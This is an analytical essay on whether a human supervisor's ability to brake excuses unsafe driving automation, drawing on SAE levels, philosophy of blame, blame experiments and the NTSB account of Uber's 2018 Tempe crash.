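# Whether a Human Driver's Ability to Brake Can Excuse Unsafe Automated Driving

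## The people who supervise automated cars, and the claim made about them

Driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates a car for minutes or hours at a time, unlike a safety feature that brakes once in an emergency. Some of these systems run with nobody in the driver's seat, while others depend on a person behind the wheel to step in when the automation gets something wrong. When a supervised car drives unsafely, its maker or operator often answers that the human could have braked.

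The supervision defence is the claim that unsafe automated behaviour is acceptable, or is not the company's fault, because a human could have intervened. Its strength depends a good deal on which human could have intervened. The word "driver" covers a trained employee in a prototype, an owner who switched on an automated feature, and a user who had no duty to watch the road. Their duties differ, and it is easy to blame one of them for failing in a duty that belongs to another.

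### Who does which part of the driving

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers and lawyers as J3016. SAE, an engineering standards body, divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. It then adds the fallback, which means taking over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. The levels run from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person reasonably could, and questions about supervision mainly concern the levels in the middle.

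| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, usually on request |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

By definition, a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver watches the road to handle them. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, gives a rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

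The levels describe individual features rather than whole cars. One car may offer a Level 2 feature for the motorway, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking itself, and the responsibilities of the person in the driver's seat change with the feature in use. After a crash, anyone judging what that person should have done must first establish which feature was running.

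### The paid safety driver

A safety driver sits in a test vehicle, watches the automated system and takes over when it fails. The company running the test chooses the driver. In California, the driver must be an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer, and the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* rules require the manufacturer to certify to the state that the driver is competent.

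The fullest description of the job is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry guide for testing Level 4 and Level 5 systems. It gives the safety driver one responsibility, operating the vehicle safely, which it divides into anticipating failures and controlling the car when one happens. Candidates need at least three years' driving experience and no serious violations over the same period. Interviewers should look for people who like new technology but aren't naively confident in it.

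Training starts in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where instructors inject faults into the system so that trainees learn how a failing car behaves. The guide rules out doing this on public roads. Trainees then drive on real streets, supervised by experienced staff. After training, the company should still brief the crew at least once a day on software changes and the system's known limits. A safety driver who gets these briefings knows the car's current weaknesses, which almost no private owner does.

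While the system drives, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium bars safety drivers from using personal phones or headphones, eating, and smoking, and limits their conversation to the operation of the vehicle. It suggests a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, and some form of driver monitoring, which uses sensors and software to check whether the person is attentive. For early-stage testing, it recommends a second crew member so that one person can watch the road while the other monitors the system.

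All this is advice. SAE International (2020) incorporated the text into its own guidance on road testing, and SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) has since added a procedure for examiners to certify a test driver's skills. Neither document proves that a particular company trained a particular driver this way. Proving that requires the company's training records, shift logs and briefing notes.

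### The owner of a car with partial automation

The owner of a Level 2 car supervises it without being hired or paid to do so. An ordinary driving licence is normally enough, and owners tend to learn from the manual, the messages on the screen and their own use of the car.

The driver's duties are still heavy. At Level 2, SAE International makes the driver responsible for watching the road, supervising the system, intervening as necessary and taking over the whole task immediately whenever the situation requires it. The driver also decides whether the feature is suitable for the road ahead. In a test programme, engineers make much of that last decision when they plan the route around what the software can handle, but in a private car the driver makes it.

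Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a current example. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes it as a Level 2 system whose driver is responsible at all times, including while the software steers, brakes and sets the speed. This applies to all five driving styles the owner can choose, from "sloth" to "Mad Max". Texting at the wheel remains illegal in California with the system on. Earlier versions checked that the driver touched the steering wheel periodically, but Tesla now uses a cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching the road.

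The headline figure of 95% is one man's estimate of how much he relies on the system, and it cannot be generalized to other owners. The man, Rohullah Hashimi, is a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco. He drives for a living, but his passengers pay him for rides, and Tesla did not recruit him as a safety driver. His working day may not include the briefings and compulsory breaks that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium had in mind.

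### The user of conditional automation

At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its limits, and the human no longer has to supervise it. SAE International calls this person a "fallback-ready user", someone who is qualified and able to drive, stays receptive to takeover requests, and responds to them in good time. For example, if a Level 3 traffic-jam feature encounters emergency crews directing cars off the motorway after a crash, it issues a takeover request, and the user takes the wheel and becomes the driver.

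The system must detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions or has failed, and issue the takeover request early enough for the user to respond properly. If the user does nothing, some cars will stop in their lane with the hazard lights on, though SAE does not require this for Level 3. Even without a request, the user has one duty, which is to notice an evident mechanical failure such as a broken suspension.

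As with Level 2, the user is typically an unpaid private owner with no formal training. SAE International expects manufacturers to explain what a feature can and cannot do, for example in the owner's manual. While the system drives, the user may look away from the road but may not fall asleep. The manufacturer's instructions and local law determine whether the user may read or watch a film.

A Level 3 user is therefore not strictly a supervising driver, which means someone who must watch the system and intervene. If a Level 3 car drives into something without having issued a request, and nothing was evidently broken, the maker cannot use the supervision defence on the ground that the user was looking elsewhere, because it had offered a system that did not need watching.

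### What a level leaves out

SAE International assigns roles according to the design of the system and the instructions to the user, regardless of how either actually performs, so the label "Level 2" does not show that the driver was able to supervise the car. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 3 user who has improperly gone to sleep is still the fallback-ready user, even though a request to take over is unlikely to wake them.

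The manufacturer assigns an automated driving feature's level based on how it intended the feature to work. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests can conclusively verify that level. No one measures how many drivers in a sample catch a Level 2 car's mistakes before the level is assigned. A company can therefore honestly classify its feature as Level 2 without knowing whether ordinary people can supervise it.

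A prototype intended to reach Level 4 counts as Level 4 during testing, even though a safety driver must watch it constantly. The level describes the product the company hopes to sell, and the safety driver's work is much closer to that of a Level 2 driver.

SAE International also describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so showing that the human had the role of driver does not by itself show that the crash was the human's fault. People outside engineering can easily miss this. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found a mismatch between the clarity the scheme provides and what those groups understand. They also found that people consider the levels when deciding which car to buy. They concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

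### The defence before a crash and after one

Before a crash, the supervision defence is that a known weakness is tolerable because a human will intervene. Uber's account of its test cars is an example. After one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the company told the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, that it had already disabled emergency braking while the cars were under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. The Board's summary of Uber's position, quoted in KQED's *NTSB: Uber Self-Driving Car Had Disabled Emergency Brake System Before Fatal Crash* (2018), continues: "The vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action."

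After a crash, the defence is that the human should have braked. Under its headline, the same KQED story reports Uber as saying "it's the driver, not its system, that was supposed to intervene". This is KQED's paraphrase, so it is better evidence of how the argument reached the public than of what Uber would have argued in court.

One of these claims can be true when the other is false. The first is a forecast about every time the weakness appears, and a company can test it before releasing the car. The second is about one person during a few seconds, and people judge it with hindsight. A jury might reasonably find that a particular driver should have braked, and a regulator might reasonably find that too many drivers in that seat would have failed to.

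There is a plausible case for relying on a human. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay from the months after the Tempe crash, compares the safety driver to a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. Society lets unskilled teenagers drive on public roads under that arrangement because they have no other way to learn. The essay proposes judging the car and its human as one system, by how often the car needs the human to intervene and how often the human fails to do so in time.

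The essay cites reports that Uber's cars needed help about every 13 miles and Google's about every 80,000. If a safety driver misses one rescue in 1,000, the Uber car would go 13,000 miles between misses and the Google car 80 million. Human drivers, by the essay's rough figures, have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. If every miss caused such a crash, the Uber car's safety driver could miss no more than about one rescue in 38,000 to match that record. This overstates the risk, because many misses would end harmlessly. But using the same miss rate for both drivers understates the Google car's risk, since people grow complacent as failures become rare. The essay acknowledges this complacency and suggests that there may be a "valley of danger" in which a system is good enough to make its supervisor complacent but not yet good enough to go without one.

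### Moral hazard and the people at risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A car owner with full theft insurance, for example, has less reason to pay for a secure garage, because the insurer will pay for a stolen car.

A company that knows of a fault and counts on a human to catch it may be in the owner's position, if other people are harmed when the human misses it. The supervisor can be injured as well as blamed. Passengers are at risk too. The California DMV lets members of the public ride in test vehicles if they pay no fare and the manufacturer receives no compensation, while the people in the back of Hashimi's Tesla are paying customers. Nearby pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists are also at risk. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* defends road testing but answers its opening question with "yes, it is putting the public at risk".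 Supervisors know that they have a job to do and passengers chose to get in, but a pedestrian crossing the road has not agreed to any of this and usually cannot tell whether anyone in the approaching car is watching.

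## Setting out the argument and what it must prove

When companies make the supervision defence, they usually say only that the driver could have braked. This leaves out most of the argument, and the missing parts depend on whether the company is speaking before or after a crash.

### The defence in steps

A company that puts a car on the road with a known weakness is relying on an argument like this:

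1. The automation will sometimes mishandle a certain hazard, such as a person crossing the road in the dark.
2. Each time, the supervising driver can brake soon enough to avoid a crash.
3. The supervising driver will do so nearly every time.
4. A company may put a car on the road if its weaknesses almost never lead to a crash.
5. So the company may put this car on the road.

After a crash, the argument is about one driver on one day:

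1. The driver could have braked soon enough to avoid the crash.
2. The driver ought to have braked.
3. The driver did not brake.
4. So the driver is to blame.
5. If the driver is to blame, the company is blameless, or less to blame than it would otherwise have been.
6. So the company is blameless, or less to blame.

In its one-sentence form, the argument depends on unstated claims, including two that are open to serious doubt: that the driver will brake nearly every time, and that the driver's blame reduces the company's.

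### Can, will and ought

"The driver could have braked" may mean that the driver was able to brake, that drivers in that position normally do brake, or that braking was the driver's job. People easily shift between these meanings, and each needs different evidence.

Almost any driver can press a brake pedal, but a driver can avoid a particular crash only if the hazard is visible, the driver has some way of telling that the car isn't dealing with it, and there is enough time left to respond. A working brake pedal does little to show that these conditions were met.

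Whether drivers will brake is a separate question from whether they ought to. The evidence for predicting what they will do is how often drivers in that position have braked before. A law, an employment contract or an owner's manual can create a duty to brake without changing how anybody behaves. A factory owner who takes the guard off a circular saw can truthfully tell the workers that they are able to keep their fingers clear of the blade, and that they ought to. Some will still lose fingers, and the owner can estimate how many from other factories' accident records.

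Some invented figures illustrate the difference between what drivers ought to do and what they will do. Suppose that a fleet of cars meets a hazard that the software mishandles 1,000 times a year. In 990 of those cases the driver has enough time to brake, and drivers do so in 95% of them. Drivers then prevent about 940 crashes, and about 60 happen. In 10 of the 60, the driver did not have enough time to brake. In the other 50, the driver could have braked and, if watching the road was the driver's job, ought to have. The company could truthfully say so after each of those 50 crashes, but it would still have released cars that it could expect to crash about 60 times a year in total.

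In general, if the software mishandles *h* hazards, a share *c* of them leave enough time, and drivers brake in a share *w* of those, the number of crashes is:

*h* × (1 − *c* × *w*)

The formula does not include what drivers ought to do. Proving after a crash that the driver had a duty to brake may show that this driver did wrong, but it cannot make the earlier design decision acceptable, because that decision covered all 1,000 cases and its safety depended on *c* and *w*.

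A company might answer that road users rely on one another to perform their duties all the time. For example, a driver going through a green light trusts the cross traffic to stop at red. This trust is reasonable because the cross traffic nearly always stops. If half of all drivers ran red lights, their duty to stop would be a poor reason to cross at full speed. A duty therefore counts in favour of a design only to the extent that people perform it, and a company can measure how often they do before it sells the car.

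### Blame is not a fixed sum

Moving from "the driver is to blame" to "the company is less to blame" assumes that blame is divided like a pie, so that a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. Some philosophers call this the pie fallacy. If two neighbours, neither aware of the other, each pour enough poison into a well to kill the person who drinks from it, each is fully responsible for the death, and neither is less to blame because of what the other did.

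The case is harder if each neighbour pours in half a lethal dose. Each then contributes only part of what kills the victim, and is arguably less responsible than a lone poisoner. Many crashes in supervised cars look like this, because the victim would have lived if either the software or the driver had done better.

Even so, the driver's guilt isn't what reduces the company's responsibility. Suppose that the driver, instead of watching a video, had fainted without warning a moment before the hazard appeared. The company's software would have made the same mistake and contributed just as much to the death. It would be odd to call the company more blameworthy because the driver was innocent. So evidence that the driver was watching a video doesn't by itself reduce the company's blame. A driver's conduct can do that only if it is so bizarre that no company could have foreseen it, and even then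 the reason is what the company could have known, not how badly the driver behaved.

Unlike blame, compensation has to add up to what the victim lost, so a court that makes several parties pay must divide that amount among them, often by percentages under a rule of comparative fault. Those percentages are not shares of blame, so one party's 70% share of the damages doesn't mean that the other party behaved only 30% badly.

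A person can also owe something without deserving blame. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* discusses a careful motorist whose well-kept car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The motorist isn't to blame, but he chose a risky activity and the pedestrian did not. Kauppinen concludes that the risk should fall on the person who chose it, and that designers should by default program cars to protect outsiders ahead of users. An owner who switches on an automated feature may have to bear some of its costs for the same reason, but it doesn't follow that the owner is at fault for failing to brake.

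### Whether the driver's choice breaks the chain

In law, a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act) is a later person's action that can end an earlier person's responsibility for the consequences of what he did. *Jimmy Doyle on human agency* (Bertram, 2005) summarises a strong philosophical version of this idea from Bertram's colleague Jimmy Doyle, who was writing about the London bombings. Doyle holds that the cause of a human action is a person and never an event, so a chain of events stops wherever somebody acts. A car company could use this to argue that, whatever its software did, a free human being then failed to brake, and the chain of events that led to the crash starts with that person.

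Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, rejects the moral form of this doctrine. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar freely chooses to kill him, and does. Blomberg compares this with Stringer shooting Mouzone himself, with the same 80% chance of success. In both cases Stringer performs a small bodily action, speaking or pulling a trigger, and intends and foresees the death that follows. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame both times. He holds that Omar is fully to blame too, so this is another case in which one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. Blomberg accepts that Anglo-American criminal law would let Stringer off, and says it may have policy reasons for this.

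Car companies don't intend crashes, so the example applies to them only in a weaker form. Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's free wrongdoing is also responsible for it, though less than fully blameworthy. His main argument doesn't cover negligence, so a company could fairly say that he hasn't proved this claim.

But Doyle's view may not help the company much, even if it is correct. It is about human actions, and a driver who fails to brake has usually not chosen to let the car hit someone. The driver was looking down, daydreaming, or waiting for the car to slow by itself. Even a driver who freely picks up a phone has chosen only to use the phone. Doyle's view fits a driver who sees the car begin to brake for a pedestrian and deliberately presses the accelerator. In that case, the company has a good answer.

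The company also gave the driver the job of catching the software's mistakes, so it had reason to consider what would happen when the driver missed one. A locksmith who knowingly fits a faulty lock can't excuse himself by saying that the burglar acted freely, because people buy locks to keep burglars out. Similarly, when a design depends on a driver's supervision, lapses by the driver are ordinary events.

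### The best case for relying on a human

None of this makes it wrong to rely on people. Engineers who build dangerous systems like to have more than one safeguard, and the safeguards don't have to be perfect. If the software misses one hazard in 100 and the driver misses one in 100, both will miss the same hazard only once in 10,000. So even a fallible driver can make a mediocre system very safe.

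The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry, and the car's occupant died. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, quote Tesla's explanation that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. If that is right, both failed for the same reason. Automation can also make drivers complacent and so worse at catching the software's failures. If the driver misses everything that the software misses, the combined figure is back to one in 100.

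A human safeguard should also supplement the others. When Uber disabled emergency braking, it removed one safeguard and relied more on the human driver.

The driving instructor with a second brake pedal is a closer comparison, and *Safety Drivers for Robocars* was right to take it seriously. But an instructor's ability to keep a learner safe depends on several things besides the pedal:

- Learners make mistakes every few minutes, so the instructor has a constant reason to watch.
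- Their mistakes usually come with some warning. A learner hesitates, looks the wrong way or approaches a junction too fast, and the instructor can see it happening.
- The instructor chooses roads to suit the learner's ability and can end the lesson.
- Teaching is the instructor's whole job for the length of the lesson.

A well-run test programme can reproduce much of the structure of a driving lesson. Its engineers plan the route, and the daily briefings and regular breaks in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guide serve the same purposes as an instructor's preparation. An early prototype may even make mistakes as often as a learner. The comparison weakens as the software improves, because mistakes become rare and may come without visible hesitation. It is weaker still for the owner of a Level 2 car, who has no training in supervision and wants to get to work. The comparison also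 doesn't fit a system designed to leave every emergency stop to the human, because driving schools don't tell pupils to leave every emergency stop to the instructor.

A more ambitious argument for supervised road testing is that it will save lives later. The essay *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* imagines a prototype that kills one person every million miles, about 80 times the human rate. Over 100 million miles of testing, it would kill 100 people. If the finished car averages one death every 500 million miles, it would cause 2,000 deaths over a trillion miles, where human drivers would cause 12,500. If each year of delay leaves a trillion such miles to human drivers, finishing the car a year earlier saves 10,500 lives.

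The calculation depends on several conditions, most of which the essay states. Cars much safer than people must be possible. Developers must need public roads to build these cars, because they can't learn enough from simulators and test tracks, or can't learn it as quickly. Delaying testing by a year must delay widespread use by roughly a year. And deaths during testing must not provoke so much public anger that they slow the whole industry, a danger the essay illustrates with Uber's shutdown after its fatal crash.

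Even if all these conditions hold, the argument gives limited help to a company that relied on a human to brake. It would support testing a car that killed 100 people, with or without anyone behind the wheel, so long as the testing went faster. According to the essay, a prototype with a good safety driver seems to expose the public to less risk than an ordinary motorist does, while one with a poor safety driver exposes it to more. The essay criticises Uber for trying to save money on safety drivers. It also opposes needless risk, so a company that could have fixed a known fault without slowing its work can't appeal to the lives it will save in ten years.

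The people who die in testing may also not be the people the finished cars would save. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, answer a similar worry about the introduction of automated cars by looking at everyone's risk in advance. A glued-in windscreen occasionally delays a rescue and someone dies as a result, but having one was still in that person's interest because it lowered their chance of dying. They make an exception where an identifiable group faces a higher risk. People who live and walk along a test route could be such a group if the safety drivers are poor.

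### When a duty to intervene is fair

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also ask when the law may require the user of an automated car to watch the road and step in. They support such a duty as long as it works. If automated cars cut accidents by 15% and watchful users cut deaths by another 15%, users would seem to have a moral obligation to watch. The duty would cover only dangers that a user could reasonably anticipate and react to in time.

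Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that a duty to intervene would keep working as the cars improved. German cars had on average one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. The user of a safer car would have nothing to do but wait for a danger that might come once in two million kilometres. If it turns out that users typically can't intervene, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue, blaming one of them for a death becomes a form of defamation. The user is publicly accused of killing somebody through inattention without ever having had a real chance to prevent the death, and the accusation is worse when it carries the authority of the state. They therefore prefer the duty as an interim arrangement while the technology develops.

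Their doubts concern fully autonomous cars that are at least as safe as an average driver. A Level 2 system depends on its driver by design, and its failures may be more frequent and easier to anticipate. For such a car, their reasoning supports a duty to supervise, provided the driver has a real chance to act.

Whether a driver had a real chance to react should be judged by what an attentive driver in the same seat could have done. Otherwise, requiring a real chance would seem to reward carelessness, because a driver who could not react in the last two seconds only because he was watching a film would be excused, while someone who had been watching the road would not. If an attentive driver would have stopped, the film-watcher is to blame for the death. If not, he is to blame for watching a film, but his inattention did not cause the death. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that drivers may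 be responsible for their own alertness and that the law could require them to pull over when it fades, though they doubt that this would work in practice.

They don't want to move all the blame to manufacturers either. They think that if automated cars save lives, this is a strong reason to keep liability from making development too risky. Users could share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, which they would pay for taking part in a risky activity, without any finding of fault. But they would not extend this protection to manufacturers in cases like the Ford Pinto. By their account, Ford knew the car had major safety defects and sold it anyway because it judged them too expensive to fix. A company that knows its car won't brake for pedestrians and leaves the problem to the driver risks falling into the same category.

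### What counts as human control

A person with a foot near the brake has some control over the car, but possibly not the kind that matters morally. Ethicists who write about autonomous weapons and vehicles use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what is missing. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting, and to the relevant facts around it.
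- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and can recognise his or her own moral responsibility for what it does.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition refers to a pedal. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian but is programmed never to brake hard, because braking hard for obstacles that aren't there makes the ride unpleasant. The car tracks its developers' wish for a smooth ride but not the much weightier reason not to kill someone. An alert driver can make up for this only if there is time. A safety driver who heard about the restriction at the morning briefing may satisfy the tracing condition, as may the engineer who imposed it, but an owner who has never heard of it does not.

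Critics can reasonably object that the tracking condition is vague, because people's reasons conflict and the condition doesn't rank them. A passenger wants to arrive sooner, for example, while a pedestrian wants to cross safely. A regulator who has to approve a particular car will need a more exact standard. But the vagueness matters less in the cases that give rise to the supervision defence, since no one involved has a serious reason for wanting the car to hit a pedestrian.

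A company cannot satisfy the tracing condition simply by naming the driver as the responsible person in its terms of use. The condition requires that person to understand the system, and signing the terms does not show that they do.

Tracing can also count against the driver. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Someone who picks up a phone while supervising a car is responsible for the same reason. An earlier decision is much harder to find when a driver's mind wanders after an uneventful hour on the motorway.

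### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what it did. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

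Elish's early example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The operators could not directly read the level of cooling water in the steam generators and had to infer it from a tank that stayed misleadingly full. Elish adds that a filter had been causing trouble for weeks and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

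The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how little it may mean to say that a human operator could have prevented a crash. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, control passed to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Lowering the nose would have corrected the stall, and more than a minute later the pilots still had over 30,000 feet in which to do it. But at very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. The manufacturer already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet changed the ones on this aircraft.

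Elish also finds a gap in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, no rule covers the interaction between pilot and machine, and only the pilot can officially be said to have failed. The SAE levels allow the same gap, since manufacturers can assign them without testing drivers.

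After Uber's crash in Tempe, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, which set out the software failures, came about two months later.

Elish is careful not to let the concept excuse bad operators. She writes that the Three Mile Island operators undoubtedly made the accident worse, and she reports the suspicion that the Tempe safety driver was streaming a television programme. She also gives a case in which the nearest human didn't take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the people who sued blamed the machine and its manufacturer.

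The phrase therefore can't settle who was responsible in a particular crash, but it gives an investigator a reason to compare how much blame the driver is receiving with how much control the driver had. A negligent driver may also be taking the blame for decisions that other people made months earlier. Elish's cases show that this can happen, but a handful of famous accidents can't show how common it is.

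### Why the defence persuades

Experiments give a better idea of how people assign blame when a human and a machine both fail. Awad and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who monitored and could override the primary driver. Either could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the primary driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve. In others, the primary driver was driving safely until the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian.

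When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no significant difference between humans and machines. When both failed, the machine received less blame if a human was supervising it. In the first study, which analyzed responses from 786 people, a machine that drove at a pedestrian received an average blame rating of 68 if another machine was monitoring it and 57 if a human was. In the second study, a fully autonomous car received 76, while a machine with a human supervisor received about 60 for the same error. The human supervisor's blame rating was about 70 in the regression results.

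So adding a human who failed to step in reduced the software's blame by 11 to 16 points, although the software had done the same thing. This looks a lot like the pie fallacy. The number of culprits can't explain the drop, because there were also two when another machine monitored the software. Nor did people think the machine was less competent, since they rated humans and machines about equally.

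These results have limits. The ratings for the "machine" combine blame for the car with blame for the company, so they don't measure blame for the manufacturer alone. In a third study, which analyzed responses from 586 people, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. The participants also read only a short scenario, whereas a juror hears days of evidence and a judge's instructions.

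Awad and colleagues point to a real crash that followed the same pattern. After the Tesla collision with the lorry, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but they report that investigators found no evidence for it. The published version of the research, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020), adds the Tempe crash as another case in which both the car and the human should have acted. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and therefore its manufacturers. He suggests that governments may need to regulate these cars' safety directly.

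A 2022 online experiment tested whether people blame the driver because they overestimate what a driver can do. It had 250 participants, 50 for each of five stories. In every story, a partially automated car drove well for a long time, then suddenly needed its driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to. The driver was either attentive or had been distracted for seconds or minutes. Some distracted drivers were using the car's entertainment system, and others had let their minds wander.

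Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's on a 100-point scale, and the less aware they thought the driver was, the less able they thought the driver was to take control. But this had no detectable effect on blame. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, with a wide margin of uncertainty, and they blamed a driver whose mind wandered as much as one who played with the entertainment system. Blame ratings for the car and its manufacturer were more than 50 points below the driver's and did not rise as the driver became less able to act. The researchers call this mismatch between blame and ability a "culpability gap".

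Participants may have had better reasons than this suggests. Many wrote that the driver had chosen to use the car and knew it needed watching, which is a claim about what the driver ought to have done. They could have been blaming the driver for getting distracted, which is fair if the driver was playing with a screen. But that doesn't explain why they judged a driver whose mind had wandered just as harshly, or why they put so little blame on a manufacturer whose design left a person with nothing to do but watch. Nobody had told the participants that supervising automation tends to wear down attention, and 201 of the 250 had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car.

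## Working out whether there was time to brake

The claim that the driver could have braked soon enough is the easiest part of the supervision defence to check, because it is mostly arithmetic. The calculation needs the car's speed, the distance to the hazard, the strength of the brakes and a starting moment. In the best-documented crash of this kind, the driver had either four seconds to brake or none, depending on which starting moment is used.

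### Stopping distance and the time budget

A car covers some ground before the brakes come on and some more while they work. While the driver notices the hazard, decides what to do and moves a foot to the pedal, the car travels at full speed. It covers its speed, *v*, multiplied by the driver's reaction time, *r*. Once the brakes are on, the speed falls steadily to zero, so the average speed during the stop is half of *v*. If the brakes slow the car at a rate *a*, the stop takes *v*/*a* seconds. Half the speed multiplied by that time is *v*²/2*a*, and the whole stopping distance is:

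*v* × *r* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

At 45 mph, a car travels 20.1 metres per second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking begins. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by about 8 m/s², which adds another 25 metres, for a total of 55. Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance.

The 1.5-second reaction time is an assumption. A driver with a foot over the pedal may be quicker, and one who has just looked up from a screen may be much slower. It is therefore better to work out how much time the situation allowed before asking whether a person could have reacted in that time.

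That allowance is the time budget, the seconds between the first moment a person could notice the hazard and the last moment at which braking would still avoid the crash. If the hazard becomes noticeable at a distance *D*, the driver can use all of that distance except what the brakes need:

(*D* − *v*² / (2 × *a*)) / *v*

For a pedestrian who comes into view 100 metres ahead of a car doing 45 mph, the budget is 3.7 seconds. The formula assumes the car must stop completely. That is right for a wall or a stop line but a little strict for a pedestrian, who may get out of the way of a car that only slows down.

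### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its final report on the Uber crash, lets us apply this arithmetic to a real case. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was driving a test route in Tempe with one safety driver, whom Uber called an operator. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had working street lights.

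The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. That was plenty of time to brake, and the failure was in how the software responded.

The software had to classify an object before it could predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The design did not account for jaywalking, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road.

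| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification and predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
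| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, directly in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits allowed.

The car did not brake at that point. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, during which the software held back braking while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber did this because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

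When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, Uber's design let the software brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. Braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

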